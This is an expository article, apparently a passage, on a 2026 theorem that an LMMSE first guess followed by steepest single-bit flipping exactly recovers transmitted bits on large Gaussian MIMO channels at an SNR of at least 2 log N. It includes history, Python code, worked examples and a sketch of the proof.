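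Theorem 2 also places no condition on the starting word or the SNR, and other evidence gives reason to doubt such a general claim. Hassibi and colleagues calculated that a random two-by-two Gaussian channel has a local minimum with probability about 15%. In their simulations, large Gaussian channels always seemed to have at least one, though they could not prove it. If they are right, a search from an arbitrary word can get stuck even in a very large system, so a correct theorem has to take the quality of the starting word into account.

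Simulations of LAS were still encouraging. Mohammed and colleagues started it from a linear minimum mean-square error (LMMSE) estimate, a standard first guess. As they increased the number of antennas into the hundreds, the SNR needed for one wrong bit in a thousand approached the SNR a single antenna would need without interference or fading. Below ten antennas, adding more initially made performance worse, and they had no theoretical explanation for this.

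At intermediate sizes, the simple version can be far from the best. Silva, Marinello Filho and Abrão (2018), in *Sequential Likelihood Ascent Search Detector for Massive MIMO Systems*, simulated a link with 32 antennas at each end and adjusted the threshold that decides when to flip a bit. With a factor of 0.8 in that rule, the detector needed 5 dB less SNR than conventional LAS to reach an error rate of one in a thousand. Both groups measured average bit-error rates, which cannot establish that a detector recovers every bit.

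### Random walks

A Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) detector also changes one bit at a time to minimise an objective f, but it sometimes accepts an increase in f and can therefore leave a local minimum. Hassibi and colleagues analysed a version that picks a random position and chooses between the current word and the one with that bit flipped, each with probability proportional to e^(−f/(2α²)). It keeps a record of the best word it has visited. The adjustable number α is the temperature. At a very high temperature the choice barely depends on f, and near zero the detector almost never accepts an increase in f.

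With α = 1, a walk at the local minimum (−1, +1) in the two-antenna example has a 31% chance of moving up to (+1, +1) when it picks the first bit. If it then picks the second bit, it has a 91% chance of moving down to the transmitted word. The climb out of such a local minimum grows with the SNR, so at a fixed temperature uphill moves become exponentially rarer.

A walk that runs long enough settles into a stationary distribution, in which the probability of each word no longer depends on where the walk began. The detector's success depends on the probability of the transmitted word in this distribution and on the mixing time, which is the number of steps the walk needs to get close to the distribution. Lowering the temperature usually raises that probability but also lengthens the mixing time.

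Hassibi and colleagues derived a temperature that handles the first quantity by keeping the average probability of the transmitted word at or above N^(−ζ), where ζ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Once the walk has mixed, it should therefore find the word in a polynomial number of steps. In simplified form, their equation for α has a real solution only when the SNR is at least 2 log N, and at that threshold α² = 2. Earlier MCMC detectors had set α to the standard deviation of the noise, which is 1 in this model.

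Bounding the mixing time was harder. If the columns of the channel matrix are orthogonal, there are no local minima and the walk mixes in about N log N steps, or 6,900 for a thousand bits. If there are local minima and the walk uses the traditional temperature, the mixing time grows without limit as the SNR rises. For the random Gaussian channel, Hassibi and colleagues wrote that polynomial mixing "remains an open problem".

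Papailiopoulos worked on this approach as a doctoral student, in the 2010 paper with Hassibi and Dimakis. The 2026 paper cites that work and the later analysis, and still lists polynomial mixing as an open question. The new theorem does not answer that question because its detector makes no random moves.

### Results for easier or different problems

Some other methods had titles or theorems that seem to come close to the 2026 result. Papailiopoulos compares several of them with it.

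Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2023) claimed that a projected-Jacobi detector, which repeatedly corrects an approximate solution and forces it back into the allowed range, achieves ML performance with complexity of order N². They analysed the error rate at a fixed SNR and simplified a central step by considering one error at a time. They did not analyse how the iterations behave, so they did not bound the total number of steps. Stojnic (2019) precisely calculated the bit-error rate of the CLuP method, also at fixed SNR, and the method needed few iterations in experiments. There was no proof that it achieves exact recovery as the SNR grows, and no polynomial bound on the number of iterations this would take.

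Liu and colleagues (2017) proved that another iterative detector, a generalized power method, recovers the bits exactly in a limited number of steps, but only with more than 320 observations per bit. At that ratio, the columns of the channel matrix are much closer to perpendicular than on a square channel, which has one observation per bit.

Exact ML detection is also possible in polynomial time when a suitable rank, the number of independent directions in which the signals can vary, stays fixed. Khan and Slock (2003) used this for a receiver with a fixed number of such directions, and Papailiopoulos and Karystinos (2010) for a receiver that does not know the channel in advance. When the rank is low, all but a polynomial number of candidate words can be excluded geometrically. On the square Gaussian channel the rank is N, which grows with the problem, so these methods no longer run in polynomial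 time.

Approximate message passing had the most precise theory of average errors, but it too lacked a theorem about recovering every bit at this SNR.

### How old the problem was

The figure of 25 years counts from *On the expected complexity of sphere decoding*, which studied the average running time of one exact algorithm. By 2005, Jaldén and Ottersten had shown that this average grows exponentially with problem size at a fixed SNR. Whether a different detector could match exhaustive search in polynomial time remained open.

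The precise question that the 2026 theorem answers is about 17 years old. It dates from 2009, when Hansen and colleagues published the first definite SNR for researchers to aim for. The phrase "25-year-old problem" is fair for the line of research, which goes back to 2001, but not for this specific question.

Hassibi and Vikalo wanted to compute the ML word at the noise levels of working systems. At a fixed SNR and large N, that word almost certainly contains some wrong bits, but it can still be useful on a link with an error-correcting code. Papailiopoulos's detector has a guarantee only at SNRs of 2 log N and above, so the new theorem leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find the ML word on typical Gaussian channels at a fixed SNR.

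## The two-step detector

Papailiopoulos's detector rounds an LMMSE estimate to signs and then runs a likelihood-ascent search that always flips whichever single bit lowers the cost most.

Let a = √(ρ/N), so the squared error of a word x is f(x) = ‖y − a·Hx‖². Hᵀ is the channel matrix H with its rows and columns exchanged. In the N×N matrix G = HᵀH, the entry G_ij is the dot product of columns i and j of H, so the diagonal entries G_jj are the squared lengths of the columns.

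### Step one: a linear first guess

The detector computes a list b of N real numbers:

b = (1/a)·(G + (N/ρ)·I)⁻¹·Hᵀy

I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse. In practice, a program solves N linear equations instead of computing the inverse.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Hᵀy contains the dot product of the received signal with each column of H, which measures how closely the signal matches the pattern of each transmitting antenna. Engineers call this the matched filter. The patterns overlap, so each dot product also includes contributions from the other antennas.

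Multiplying by the inverse of G alone, a method called zero-forcing, would remove the overlap completely. It solves y = a·Hb as if there were no noise. According to TU Berlin's *MIMO Detection*, zero-forcing amplifies the noise, especially when some columns of H nearly cancel each other. The extra term N/ρ, the ratio of the noise power to the signal power from one antenna, limits this amplification.

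A link with one antenna at each end shows how zero-forcing and LMMSE differ. If the antenna's signal arrives with strength c = a·h, zero-forcing divides the received value by c, while LMMSE multiplies it by c/(c² + 1). At c = 10 the two factors are 0.1 and 0.099. At c = 0.1 they are 10 and 0.099, so zero-forcing magnifies the noise tenfold and LMMSE gives an estimate close to zero. Both estimates have the same sign when there is only one antenna, but with many antennas, zero-forcing spreads the magnified noise from one weak combination of signals into the estimates of many bits. Vardhan, Mohammed and colleagues (2008), in *Large MIMO Detection*, simulated 600 antennas at each end and found that zero-forcing got close to half the bits wrong at low SNR.

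The same list b also minimises f(b) + ‖b‖² over all lists of real numbers. The first term is small when b fits the received signal well, and the second penalises large entries. If each bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1, no other linear formula has a lower average squared error, which is why the method is called linear minimum mean-square error.

The detector then replaces each entry of b with its sign. An entry of exactly zero becomes +1, although such an entry occurs with probability zero under the Gaussian model. The factor 1/a puts b on the same scale as the transmitted word and does not affect the signs.

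### Step two: steepest bit flipping

For the current word x, let r = y − a·Hx be the residual, the part of the received signal that x leaves unexplained, and let q = Hᵀr. Flipping bit j changes the residual to r + 2a·x_j·H_j, where H_j is column j of H. The new cost is

‖r + 2a·x_j·H_j‖² = ‖r‖² + 4a·x_j·q_j + 4a²·G_jj

The gain from the flip is the old cost minus the new one:

gain_j = −4a·x_j·q_j − 4a²·G_jj

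The second term always increases the cost, so a flip lowers it only when q_j has the opposite sign to x_j and a magnitude greater than a·G_jj.

The detector computes all N gains and flips the bit with the largest, taking the lowest-numbered bit in a tie. If it flips bit i, whose sign was s before the flip, it updates q by adding a multiple of column i of G, written G_i:

new q = q + 2a·s·G_i

It can then compute the new gains without going back to y or H. The search ends in one of two ways:

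- If no gain reaches 1/N, the detector returns the current word.
- If it has made 4N⌈log₂N⌉ flips, it returns the current word regardless of the gains. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

For 1,000 bits, the smallest acceptable gain is 0.001 and the limit is 40,000 flips. Correcting a single wrong bit typically gains far more than this minimum, about 55 at an SNR of 13.8. Since every flip lowers the objective, the search can never return to an earlier word and would eventually stop even without the limit. But with 2^N possible words, that could take a long time, and the limit guarantees a short running time even on a channel where the search goes badly.

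The detector cannot identify which bits are wrong, so it sometimes flips a correct one. It can change a correct first guess to a wrong one if noise makes a neighbouring word fit the received signal better. But Sun (2007) proved in *A Family of Likelihood Ascent Search Multiuser Detectors* that a search of this kind never increases the probability of returning a wrong word when all words are equally likely.

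The whole detector fits into a short Python function:

```python
import numpy as np

def detect(y, H, rho):
    N = len(y)
    a = np.sqrt(rho / N)
    G = H.T @ H

    # Step one: LMMSE estimate, rounded to signs
    b = np.linalg.solve(G + (N / rho) * np.eye(N), H.T @ y) / a
    x = np.where(b >= 0, 1, -1)

    # Step two: steepest bit flipping
    q = H.T @ (y - a * (H @ x))
    limit = 4 * N * max(1, (N - 1).bit_length())
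    for _ in range(limit):
        gain = -4 * a * x * q - 4 * a**2 * np.diag(G)
        i = np.argmax(gain)
        if gain[i] < 1 / N:
            break
        q = q + 2 * a * x[i] * G[:, i]
        x[i] = -x[i]
    return x
```

For N of at least 2, the expression `(N - 1).bit_length()` equals ⌈log₂N⌉.

### A worked example

Take N = 2 and ρ = 2, so that a = 1 and N/ρ = 1. The channel matrix has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), and the transmitter sends (+1, +1). Without noise, the receiver would get (3, 1). The noise is (0.4, −1.8), so the receiver gets y = (3.4, −0.8).

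The columns of H are (2, 0) and (1, 1). Their dot products give G the rows (4, 2) and (2, 2), and Hᵀy is (6.8, 2.6). Adding 1 to each diagonal entry of G gives the equations for the LMMSE estimate:

5b₁ + 2b₂ = 6.8

2b₁ + 3b₂ = 2.6

The solution is b₁ = 15.2/11, or about 1.38, and b₂ = −0.6/11, or about −0.05. Rounding gives (+1, −1), which is wrong in the second bit. The estimate of that bit was so close to zero that its sign was little better than a guess.

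For step two, the word (+1, −1) would have produced the signal (1, −1) without noise. The residual is therefore (2.4, 0.2), and q = (4.8, 2.6). The gains are

gain₁ = −4·(+1)·4.8 − 4·4 = −35.2

gain₂ = −4·(−1)·2.6 − 4·2 = 2.4

The second gain is above the minimum of 1/N = 0.5, so the detector flips the second bit and reaches (+1, +1). This changes q to (4.8, 2.6) − 2·(2, 2) = (0.8, −1.4). Both gains are now negative, at −19.2 and −2.4, so the detector stops at the transmitted word after one of its eight allowed flips.

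| Word | Cost | Gain from flipping bit 1 | Gain from flipping bit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1), the word sent | 3.40 | −19.2 | −2.4 |
| (+1, −1), the first guess | 5.80 | −35.2 | 2.4 |
| (−1, +1) | 22.6 | 19.2 | −18.4 |
| (−1, −1) | 41.0 | 35.2 | 18.4 |

Here the search would have reached the transmitted word from any starting point, because each of the other three words has a neighbour with a lower cost. In the two-antenna example in the first section, however, a search could get stuck at (−1, +1).

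Rounding the matched filter output (6.8, 2.6) would have given the right word immediately, but only by luck. On a large square Gaussian channel, this rounding gets about one bit in six wrong, however high the SNR, because the columns overlap.

### Running time

Step one takes most of the computation. G has N² entries, each a sum of N products, so computing it takes order N³ operations. Solving the N equations by elimination also takes order N³. The same cubic scaling was already known from code-division multiple access (CDMA), where many users share one radio band by using different codes. *Iterative implementation of linear multiuser detection for dynamic asynchronous CDMA systems* gives an operation count of order K³ for the LMMSE detector with K users and proposes iterative approximations to reduce it.

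Step two first computes the initial residual and q, which takes order N² operations. Each flip then takes order N operations, because the detector adds one column of G to q, recomputes N gains and finds the largest. There are at most 4N⌈log₂N⌉ flips, so the total is of order N² log N. Recomputing q from the residual after each flip, instead of using the update formula, would take order N² operations per flip and raise the bound for the whole search to order N³ log N, more than step one.

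| N | N³ | Flip limit | Flip limit × N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2,800 | 280,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 40,000 | 40,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 10^12 | 560,000 | 5.6 × 10^9 |

The table leaves out constant factors, which are small for both steps. If each exact real-number calculation counts as one operation, the complete detector takes O(N³) operations on every input, whether or not it finds the right word.

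Searches usually end long before the limit. In all of Sun's simulations of CDMA systems, the average number of flips was below 0.81 per bit, which would be fewer than 810 flips for 1,000 bits. When the channel stays the same for several words, the receiver can also save work in step one by reusing G and the elimination, which depend only on H and ρ. The first guess for each further word then takes only order N² operations.

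### A classical detector

Papailiopoulos writes that "the detector itself is classical." The bit-flipping step is older than its use in MIMO. Yi Sun, an electrical engineer at the City College of New York, traces it to work on restoring digital images in the early 1990s. A black-and-white image of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 unknown values, so a practical method could do only a little computation for each one.

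Those image methods used a Hopfield network, a set of simple units that repeatedly switch between two states. In the original version, many units could switch at once, and the network could keep returning to the same states because two switches that each improve the result alone can make it worse together. Sun's modified rule switches a unit only if the improvement is large enough to outweigh any harm from other units switching at the same time. When only one unit can switch at a time, the rule requires only that the switch improve the result.

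In 1998 Sun applied these methods to CDMA and proposed a "fastest-metric-descent" rule, which chooses the flip that lowers the metric most. Other researchers published algorithms in 2000 and 2001 that, according to Sun, were identical to his when they changed one bit at a time.

Vardhan and colleagues applied likelihood-ascent search to large MIMO systems in 2008. They started it from a matched filter, zero-forcing or MMSE estimate (MMSE is the same linear formula as LMMSE here), and tested the bits in a fixed circular order instead of choosing the one with the largest gain. Their detector took on the order of N² operations per bit on a square channel, or N³ for the whole word, the same as in the 2026 theorem. In their simulations with 200 antennas at each end, the bits were almost as reliable as if each had travelled over its own link without interference.

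They also found that the choice of first guess hardly mattered with 200 or more antennas, and suggested the matched filter because it needs no matrix inverse. Papailiopoulos's theorem does not cover the matched-filter version, because the proof requires a first guess whose share of wrong bits shrinks toward zero as N grows, and the matched filter does not provide one.

The closest predecessor is the detector that Mohammed and colleagues described later in 2008. It can start from the MMSE estimate. At each step, it makes the single-symbol change that lowers the objective most, then updates its calculations using one column of G. It stops when no such change lowers the objective. For signals of +1 and −1, Papailiopoulos's version differs only in that it requires each flip to lower the objective by at least 1/N and limits the number of flips.

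Papailiopoulos used single-flip search, which *The Family of LML Detectors and the Family of LAS Detectors* ranks as the least accurate method in its family. Making a rough estimate and then correcting it locally was already a familiar approach in other fields. Papailiopoulos cites earlier uses in finding hidden groups in networks and in filling in the missing entries of large tables.

The paper claims a new guarantee for an old algorithm, exact recovery at an SNR of 2 log N or higher. The University of Wisconsin-Madison press summary says that the two AI models helped to "develop and verify possible solutions", which readers could easily take to mean that the algorithm itself is new.

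## Why the first guess is close enough

The bit-flipping step needs a starting word whose share of wrong bits tends to zero as N grows. Papailiopoulos proves that when the SNR is at least 2 log N, the first guess has at most N/(log N)^(1/4) wrong bits, rounded up, with probability tending to one.

The proof bounds the total squared error of the estimate before rounding, rather than tracking each bit. This total is easier to calculate than the number of wrong signs.

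### Wrong signs and squared error

Suppose the transmitter sent +1 in position j and the detector rounds its estimate b_j to −1. Then b_j is negative, so it is more than 1 away from the correct value. The same reasoning applies when the detector rounds a −1 to +1. Each wrong sign therefore adds at least 1 to the squared error ‖b − x*‖², so the number of wrong bits cannot exceed it.

In the previous section's example, the transmitter sent (+1, +1) and the LMMSE estimate was (1.38, −0.05). The squared errors are 0.15 and 1.11, which add up to 1.26, but only the second bit is wrong. The correct bit also adds to the total, so the squared error usually overstates the number of wrong bits.

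### Squared error as a trace

Let B = (I + (ρ/N)·G)⁻¹, where G = HᵀH as before. Substituting the received signal into the LMMSE formula gives the error of the estimate:

b − x* = −Bx* + √(ρ/N)·BHᵀw

The term −Bx* would remain even without noise, because LMMSE shrinks its estimates and leaves the signals partly mixed. The other term is the noise that gets through. The trace of a square matrix, written tr, is the sum of the entries on its diagonal. For a fixed channel, the squared error averaged over the noise is

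x*ᵀB²x* + tr(B) − tr(B²)

With one antenna at each end and signal strength c, B is the single number 1/(c² + 1), and the expression reduces to B. At c = 10, B is 0.0099. At c = 0.1, it is 0.99, barely better than ignoring the received signal and estimating zero.

With more antennas, x*ᵀB²x* also contains the off-diagonal entries of B², with signs that depend on the transmitted word. These entries average to zero over random channels. Reversing the signs in column i of H, which is equally likely either way, reverses the off-diagonal entries in row i of B². Only the diagonal survives, so x*ᵀB²x* averages to the same value as tr(B²) and the two cancel. Writing E for the average over channel and noise,

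E‖b − x*‖² = E tr(B)

Papailiopoulos derives the same identity from the fact that a Gaussian channel has the same distribution after any rotation. The identity holds for every transmitted word, but only on average over channels. For the channel in the worked example, tr(B) is 0.73, while the average squared error is 0.46 if the transmitter sends (+1, +1) and 0.99 if it sends (+1, −1).

The trace is also a rough count of the directions lost in noise. The matrix G/N multiplies a signal in each of N perpendicular directions by a number λ, called an eigenvalue, and tr(B) is the sum of 1/(1 + ρλ) over these directions. A direction adds almost nothing to the sum if λ is far above 1/ρ and almost 1 if λ is far below it. In the second case, the channel weakens signals in that direction so much that noise drowns them out. Raising ρ lowers every term, so the proof only has to bound the trace at ρ =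 2 log N.

### Removing one row at a time

Let u_i be row i of H, written as a column, so that G is the sum of the N matrices u_i·u_iᵀ. For a fixed matrix M and a vector u of independent standard Gaussian entries, uᵀMu has average tr(M), because the square of each entry averages 1 and the product of two different entries averages 0. This doesn't connect u_iᵀBu_i to tr(B), because B depends on u_i and is smallest in the directions that the rows measure well.

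Papailiopoulos therefore removes row i first. Let B₋ᵢ be the matrix B computed without that row, which makes it independent of u_i, and let

q_i = (ρ/N)·u_iᵀB₋ᵢu_i

A formula that Jack Sherman and Winifred Morrison published in 1950 gives the effect of restoring the row:

(ρ/N)·u_iᵀBu_i = q_i/(1 + q_i)

Adding these quantities over all rows gives the trace of (ρ/N)·GB. Since B is the inverse of I + (ρ/N)·G, this matrix equals I − B, and its trace is N − tr(B). Rearranging gives an exact identity:

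tr(B) = Σ 1/(1 + q_i), summed over i from 1 to N

In the worked example, q₁ is 4.5 and q₂ is 0.83, so 1/5.5 + 1/1.83 is 0.73, as expected. Leaving the first row in B would have reduced q₁ from 4.5 to 0.82, which shows how strongly a row influences the matrix that contains it.

In a large system, q_i should be close to (ρ/N)·tr(B₋ᵢ). Removing a row raises the trace by at most 1, so q_i should also be close to (ρ/N)·tr(B). Putting this into the identity gives an equation with the trace on both sides:

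tr(B) ≈ N / (1 + (ρ/N)·tr(B))

If the trace were much larger than N/√ρ, the right-hand side would be much smaller than N/√ρ, and if the trace were much smaller, the right-hand side would be much larger. The solution must therefore be of order N/√ρ, which is N/√(log N) at the threshold.

### From an estimate to a bound

The proof replaces both approximations with inequalities. Let m be the average of tr(B) at ρ = 2 log N. All the rows have the same distribution, so m/N is the average of 1/(1 + q₁). To bound m from above, the proof must show that q₁ is rarely small.

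The trace without row 1, tr(B₋₁), averages at least m. Replacing any other row changes it by at most 2, because removing the old row and adding the new one each change it by at most 1. By McDiarmid's inequality, a quantity that depends on many independent inputs rarely falls far below its average if no single input can change it much. So tr(B₋₁) is at least m/2, except with probability at most e^(−m²/(8N)).

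Row 1 is independent of B₋₁, so a standard bound for Gaussian numbers then applies. It shows that u₁ᵀB₋₁u₁ is at least half of tr(B₋₁), except with probability at most e^(−m/32). When both conditions hold, q₁ is at least m·log N/(2N). When either fails, 1/(1 + q₁) is still at most 1. Together these facts give

m/N ≤ 1/(1 + m·log N/(2N)) + e^(−m²/(8N)) + e^(−m/32)

If m is at most 4√(N log N), it is already far smaller than the proof needs for large N. If m is larger, the two exponential terms are at most 1/N² each, and the inequality reduces to m² ≤ 2N²/log N + 2. In both cases, for all sufficiently large N,

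E tr(B) ≤ 2N/√(log N)

This is also a bound on the average number of wrong bits. To turn it into a statement about nearly all transmissions, Papailiopoulos uses Markov's inequality: the probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds t is at most its average divided by t. With t = N/(log N)^(1/4), the probability of too many wrong bits is at most

(2N/√(log N)) / (N/(log N)^(1/4)) = 2/(log N)^(1/4)

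This bound tends to zero extremely slowly. It falls below 1 only at about nine million bits, and below 10% only when N has more than 69,000 digits. The theorem still holds because the proof adds the bound once to the other failure probabilities instead of multiplying it by the number of flips. The exponent 1/4 is chosen for convenience, and the same argument works for N/√(log N) times any quantity that grows without limit.

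### The Marchenko–Pastur prediction

Random-matrix theory gives a sharper value for the trace. In 1967 Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur found how the eigenvalues of matrices such as G/N are distributed when N is large. For a square channel they spread over the range from 0 to 4 with density √((4 − x)/x)/(2π), which is highest near zero. Averaging 1/(1 + ρx) over this distribution gives

tr(B)/N → (√(1 + 4ρ) − 1)/(2ρ)

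for any fixed ρ as N grows. This is also the exact solution of the approximate equation for tr(B). For large ρ it is close to 1/√ρ, so at ρ = 2 log N it predicts a trace of about 0.71·N/√(log N), a little over a third of the proven bound. Papailiopoulos credits the mathematician Boaz Nadler with pointing out this prediction, and also the reason it cannot simply replace the proof.

The Marchenko–Pastur law is a limit for large N, and the formula follows from it when ρ stays fixed. In the theorem ρ grows with N, so 1/(1 + ρx) is increasingly concentrated on the eigenvalues closest to zero. The law alone does not rule out that a fraction 1/log log N of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, because that fraction vanishes as N grows and would leave the limiting distribution unchanged. Each zero eigenvalue adds 1 to the trace, so the trace would then be at least N/log log N, much more than N/√(log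 N).

Mathematicians call the boundary at zero the hard edge. Cacciapuoti, Maltsev and Schlein (2012), in *Local Marchenko-Pastur Law at the Hard Edge of Sample Covariance Matrices*, proved that the law is accurate there even on intervals that contain few eigenvalues. Their proof also starts from a formula that removes one column at a time. Kafetzopoulos and Maltsev (2022), in *Local Marchenko-Pastur law at the hard edge of the Sample Covariance ensemble*, sharpened the error bounds and extended them to sums like the one in tr(B). Both papers treat matrices with complex entries.

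An older theorem, which Papailiopoulos does not use, is enough to justify the prediction for the average trace. Götze and Tikhomirov (2007) proved in *The rate of convergence of spectra of sample covariance matrices* that the expected share of eigenvalues below any given point differs from the Marchenko–Pastur value by at most a constant times 1/√N, including for square matrices. As x increases from 0, 1/(1 + ρx) only falls, from 1 toward 0, so its average can be off by no more than the same amount, however large ρ is. At ρ = 2 log N the predicted value is about 1/√(2 log N), and an error of order 1/√N is negligible by comparison. The leave-one-row proof uses more elementary tools and reaches a weaker constant, which is sufficient for the theorem.

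### Why LMMSE alone is not enough

For N = 1,000 and ρ = 13.8, the Marchenko–Pastur formula gives a mean-square error of 0.235 per bit. The total squared error is then about 235, so on average at most 235 bits are wrong. The actual number is probably much lower, because most of the squared error comes from estimates that have the right sign but the wrong size.

A better estimate uses the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR), the power of the wanted bit in its estimate divided by the power of everything else there. *Asymptotic Performance of Linear Receivers in MIMO Fading Channels* (Kumar, Caire and Moustakas, 2008) gives the SINR of bit k after LMMSE as 1/B_kk − 1, where B_kk is the k-th diagonal entry of B. In the worked example, the SINR is 2.67 for the first bit and 1.2 for the second, which LMMSE got wrong.

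On a large square channel every bit has nearly the same SINR. Müller, Alfano and colleagues (2013), in *Applications of Large Random Matrices in Communications Engineering*, derive its limit, which in this model is

γ = (√(1 + 4ρ) − 1)/2

An equivalent form is γ = ρ/(1 + γ). In the denominator, 1 is the noise power and γ is the remaining interference from the other antennas. At ρ = 13.8, γ is 3.25, so the remaining interference is more than three times as strong as the noise. The matched filter removes no interference, so its SINR is only ρ/(1 + ρ), which is always below 1. This explains its high error rate.

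When many interfering signals contribute and none dominates, their sum is approximately Gaussian and the bit-error rate is about Q(√SINR), as *On linear MMSE receivers in the presence of data-like multiuser interference* (2026) explains. For N = 1,000 this gives Q(1.80), or 0.036, which is about 36 wrong bits. The same calculation for larger systems at ρ = 2 log N gives:

| N | SINR after LMMSE | Estimated wrong bits | Wrong bits the proof allows |
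|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.25 | 36 (3.6%) | 617 (62%) |
| 1,000,000 | 4.78 | about 14,000 (1.4%) | about 519,000 (52%) |
| 1,000,000,000 | 5.96 | about 7.3 million (0.7%) | about 469 million (47%) |

As the system gets larger, the estimated share of wrong bits falls but their number grows, so LMMSE alone moves further from exact recovery. At N = 1,000, the proven limit on wrong bits is higher than the roughly 500 expected from random guessing.

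The same approximation suggests how much SNR LMMSE would need to recover every bit without any flipping. The expected number of wrong bits, N·Q(√γ), falls to about 1 when γ is near 2 log N. Since γ is close to √ρ at high SNR, this requires

ρ ≈ 4(log N)²

For 1,000 bits, this SNR is about 191, or 205 with the exact formula for γ, compared with 13.8 for the two-step detector and 27.6 for box relaxation. The figures for wrong bits and for this SNR are heuristic calculations, not theorems, and neither appears in Papailiopoulos's paper. The SNR figure is less certain because it relies on the Gaussian approximation for errors as rare as one in N.

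Kumar and colleagues proved a related limitation. When the number of antennas is fixed and the data rate rises with the SNR, the error probability of both zero-forcing and LMMSE falls much more slowly than that of the best possible receiver, even with an error-correcting code spread across the antennas.

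## Why bit flipping reaches the truth

With high probability, the LMMSE step leaves at most N/(log N)^(1/4) wrong bits, and the bit-flipping search has to correct all of them. The search could fail by stopping at a wrong word, drifting too far from the transmitted word, or reaching its flip limit too early. Papailiopoulos rules out these failures by bounding the objective value of every word near the transmitted one.

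### Why a bound for one word is not enough

The search computes each flip from the same random numbers that determine which wrong words are local minima, so a bound for a word fixed in advance does not cover the word where the search ends. The 2008 proof by Mohammed and colleagues has this gap. A union bound could in principle close it by multiplying the failure probability for one word by the number of words, but this requires knowing how quickly that probability shrinks as N grows. Mohammed and colleagues relied on the strong law of large numbers, which guarantees that certain averages converge but gives no rate.

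Another way to avoid the problem is to use separate data for each step, as Ndaoud and Tsybakov's method for finding nonzero entries does. But in MIMO detection, a search that could use only half of the N observations would have a threshold of 4 log N instead of 2 log N, based on the count of one-bit neighbours. Fresh data would also help only with the first flip, because every later flip depends on data that the search has already used.

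Papailiopoulos instead proves bounds that hold simultaneously for every word in a Hamming ball, here the set of words with at most 4N/(log N)^(1/4) wrong bits, rounded up. That limit is four times the number of wrong bits the first guess may have. If the bounds hold throughout the ball, they hold at every word the search visits there, whatever route it takes.

The proof works even though the first guess depends on the same channel and noise. It adds the probability of a bad first guess to the probability that some bound fails, and the probability that either happens is at most this sum, whether or not the events are independent.

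### Two exact identities

Let S be the error set, the positions where the current word x is wrong, and let k be its size. As in the one-bit calculation, h_i is column i of the channel matrix multiplied by the sign that antenna i sent. Let v be the sum of the columns h_i over all positions in S. Each wrong bit shifts the predicted signal by twice its column's contribution, so the residual is w + 2√(ρ/N)·v. The transmitted word costs ‖w‖², and subtracting this gives the excess cost of x:

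f(x) − f(x*) = (4ρ/N)·‖v‖² + 4√(ρ/N)·(w·v)

The ‖v‖² term penalizes the wrong bits and cannot be negative. The w·v term comes from the noise and can have either sign. With a single wrong bit, the formula reduces to the 4T from the one-bit calculation.

The search also needs a good flip at every wrong word. Correcting the wrong bit i lowers the cost by

gain_i = 4√(ρ/N)·(h_i·w) + (8ρ/N)·(h_i·v) − (4ρ/N)·‖h_i‖²

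The dot product h_i·v mixes column i with all the other wrong columns, which makes a single gain hard to control. Papailiopoulos therefore adds up the gains of all the wrong bits. The dot products h_i·v then add up to v·v, which is ‖v‖², and the result is

Σ gain_i = 4·[(ρ/N)·(2‖v‖² − Σ‖h_i‖²) + √(ρ/N)·(w·v)]

where both sums run over the positions in S. If k gains add up to at least k times some number, at least one of them is no smaller than that number. The search compares all N possible flips and takes the best, so its own gain is at least as large.

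The word (−1, −1) from the detector's worked example, where both bits are wrong, provides a check. The columns (2, 0) and (1, 1) sum to v = (3, 1), and the noise is w = (0.4, −1.8), so ‖v‖² = 10 and w·v = −0.6. The excess cost is 40 − 2.4 = 37.6, which matches the difference between 41.0 and 3.40. The summed gain is 4·(20 − 6 − 0.6) = 53.6, which matches 35.2 + 18.4.

On a large random channel, ‖v‖² and Σ‖h_i‖² are both usually close to Nk. If the noise term is small, the excess cost and the summed gain are both about 4ρk, or 4ρ for each wrong bit.

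The two-antenna example from the first section shows how this can go wrong. In its first transmission, the word (−1, +1) has both bits wrong but is a local minimum, so flipping either bit alone doesn't lower the cost. With the transmitted signs included, the columns are (1, 0.3) and (−0.6, −0.9), whose squared lengths sum to 2.26. They point in nearly opposite directions, so their sum v is only (0.4, −0.6) and ‖v‖² is 0.52. With w·v = 0.24, the summed gain is 4·(1.04 − 2.26 + 0.24) = −3.92.

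Without noise, a wrong word can be a local minimum only if ‖v‖² is at most half of Σ‖h_i‖², so the wrong columns must largely cancel. The rest of the probability argument shows that inside the ball, almost surely, the columns never cancel that much and the noise never makes up the difference.

### The outer region

Papailiopoulos splits the ball into two regions by the number of wrong bits. Words in the outer region have more than N/(log N)³ wrong bits, and words in the inner region have fewer, but at least one. Rough bounds are enough in the outer region.

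For a fixed error set, the entries of v are independent Gaussians with variance k. The squared length ‖v‖² differs from its average, Nk, by more than 25% with probability at most 2e^(−N/128). The logarithm of the number of words in the ball is at most of order N·log log N/(log N)^(1/4), which is eventually smaller than any fixed fraction of N. By the union bound, ‖v‖² is therefore within 25% of its average for every error set in the ball, with probability tending to one.

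This step depends on a good first guess because each word has a failure probability of e^(−N/128), which is far too large to rule out a failure among all of the roughly e^(0.69N) words. It is small enough for the words near the transmitted one because there are far fewer of them.

The noise needs a separate bound. For a fixed channel that satisfies the 25% bound, √(ρ/N)·(w·v) is a Gaussian number with a standard deviation of at most √(1.25ρk). The proof requires its magnitude to be at most ρk/8. At an SNR of 2 log N, a fixed error set violates this with probability at most

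2e^(−k·log N/80)

The number of error sets of size k is at most (eN/k)^k. In the outer region N/k is less than (log N)³, so this is at most

e^(k·(1 + 3 log log N))

Since log log N grows much more slowly than log N, the probability eventually becomes small enough to offset the number of sets, but only when N is enormous. Summing over all k still gives a failure probability that tends to zero.

It remains to put the least favourable values into the identities:

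- The excess cost is at least 4·(3/4 − 1/8)·ρk = 2.5ρk.
- The excess cost is at most 4·(5/4 + 1/8)·ρk = 5.5ρk.
- The summed gain is at least 4·(2·3/4 − 5/4 − 1/8)·ρk = 0.5ρk.

So every word in the outer region has a wrong bit whose correction lowers the cost by at least ρ/2. This is an eighth of the typical gain, but it is more than enough for the search.

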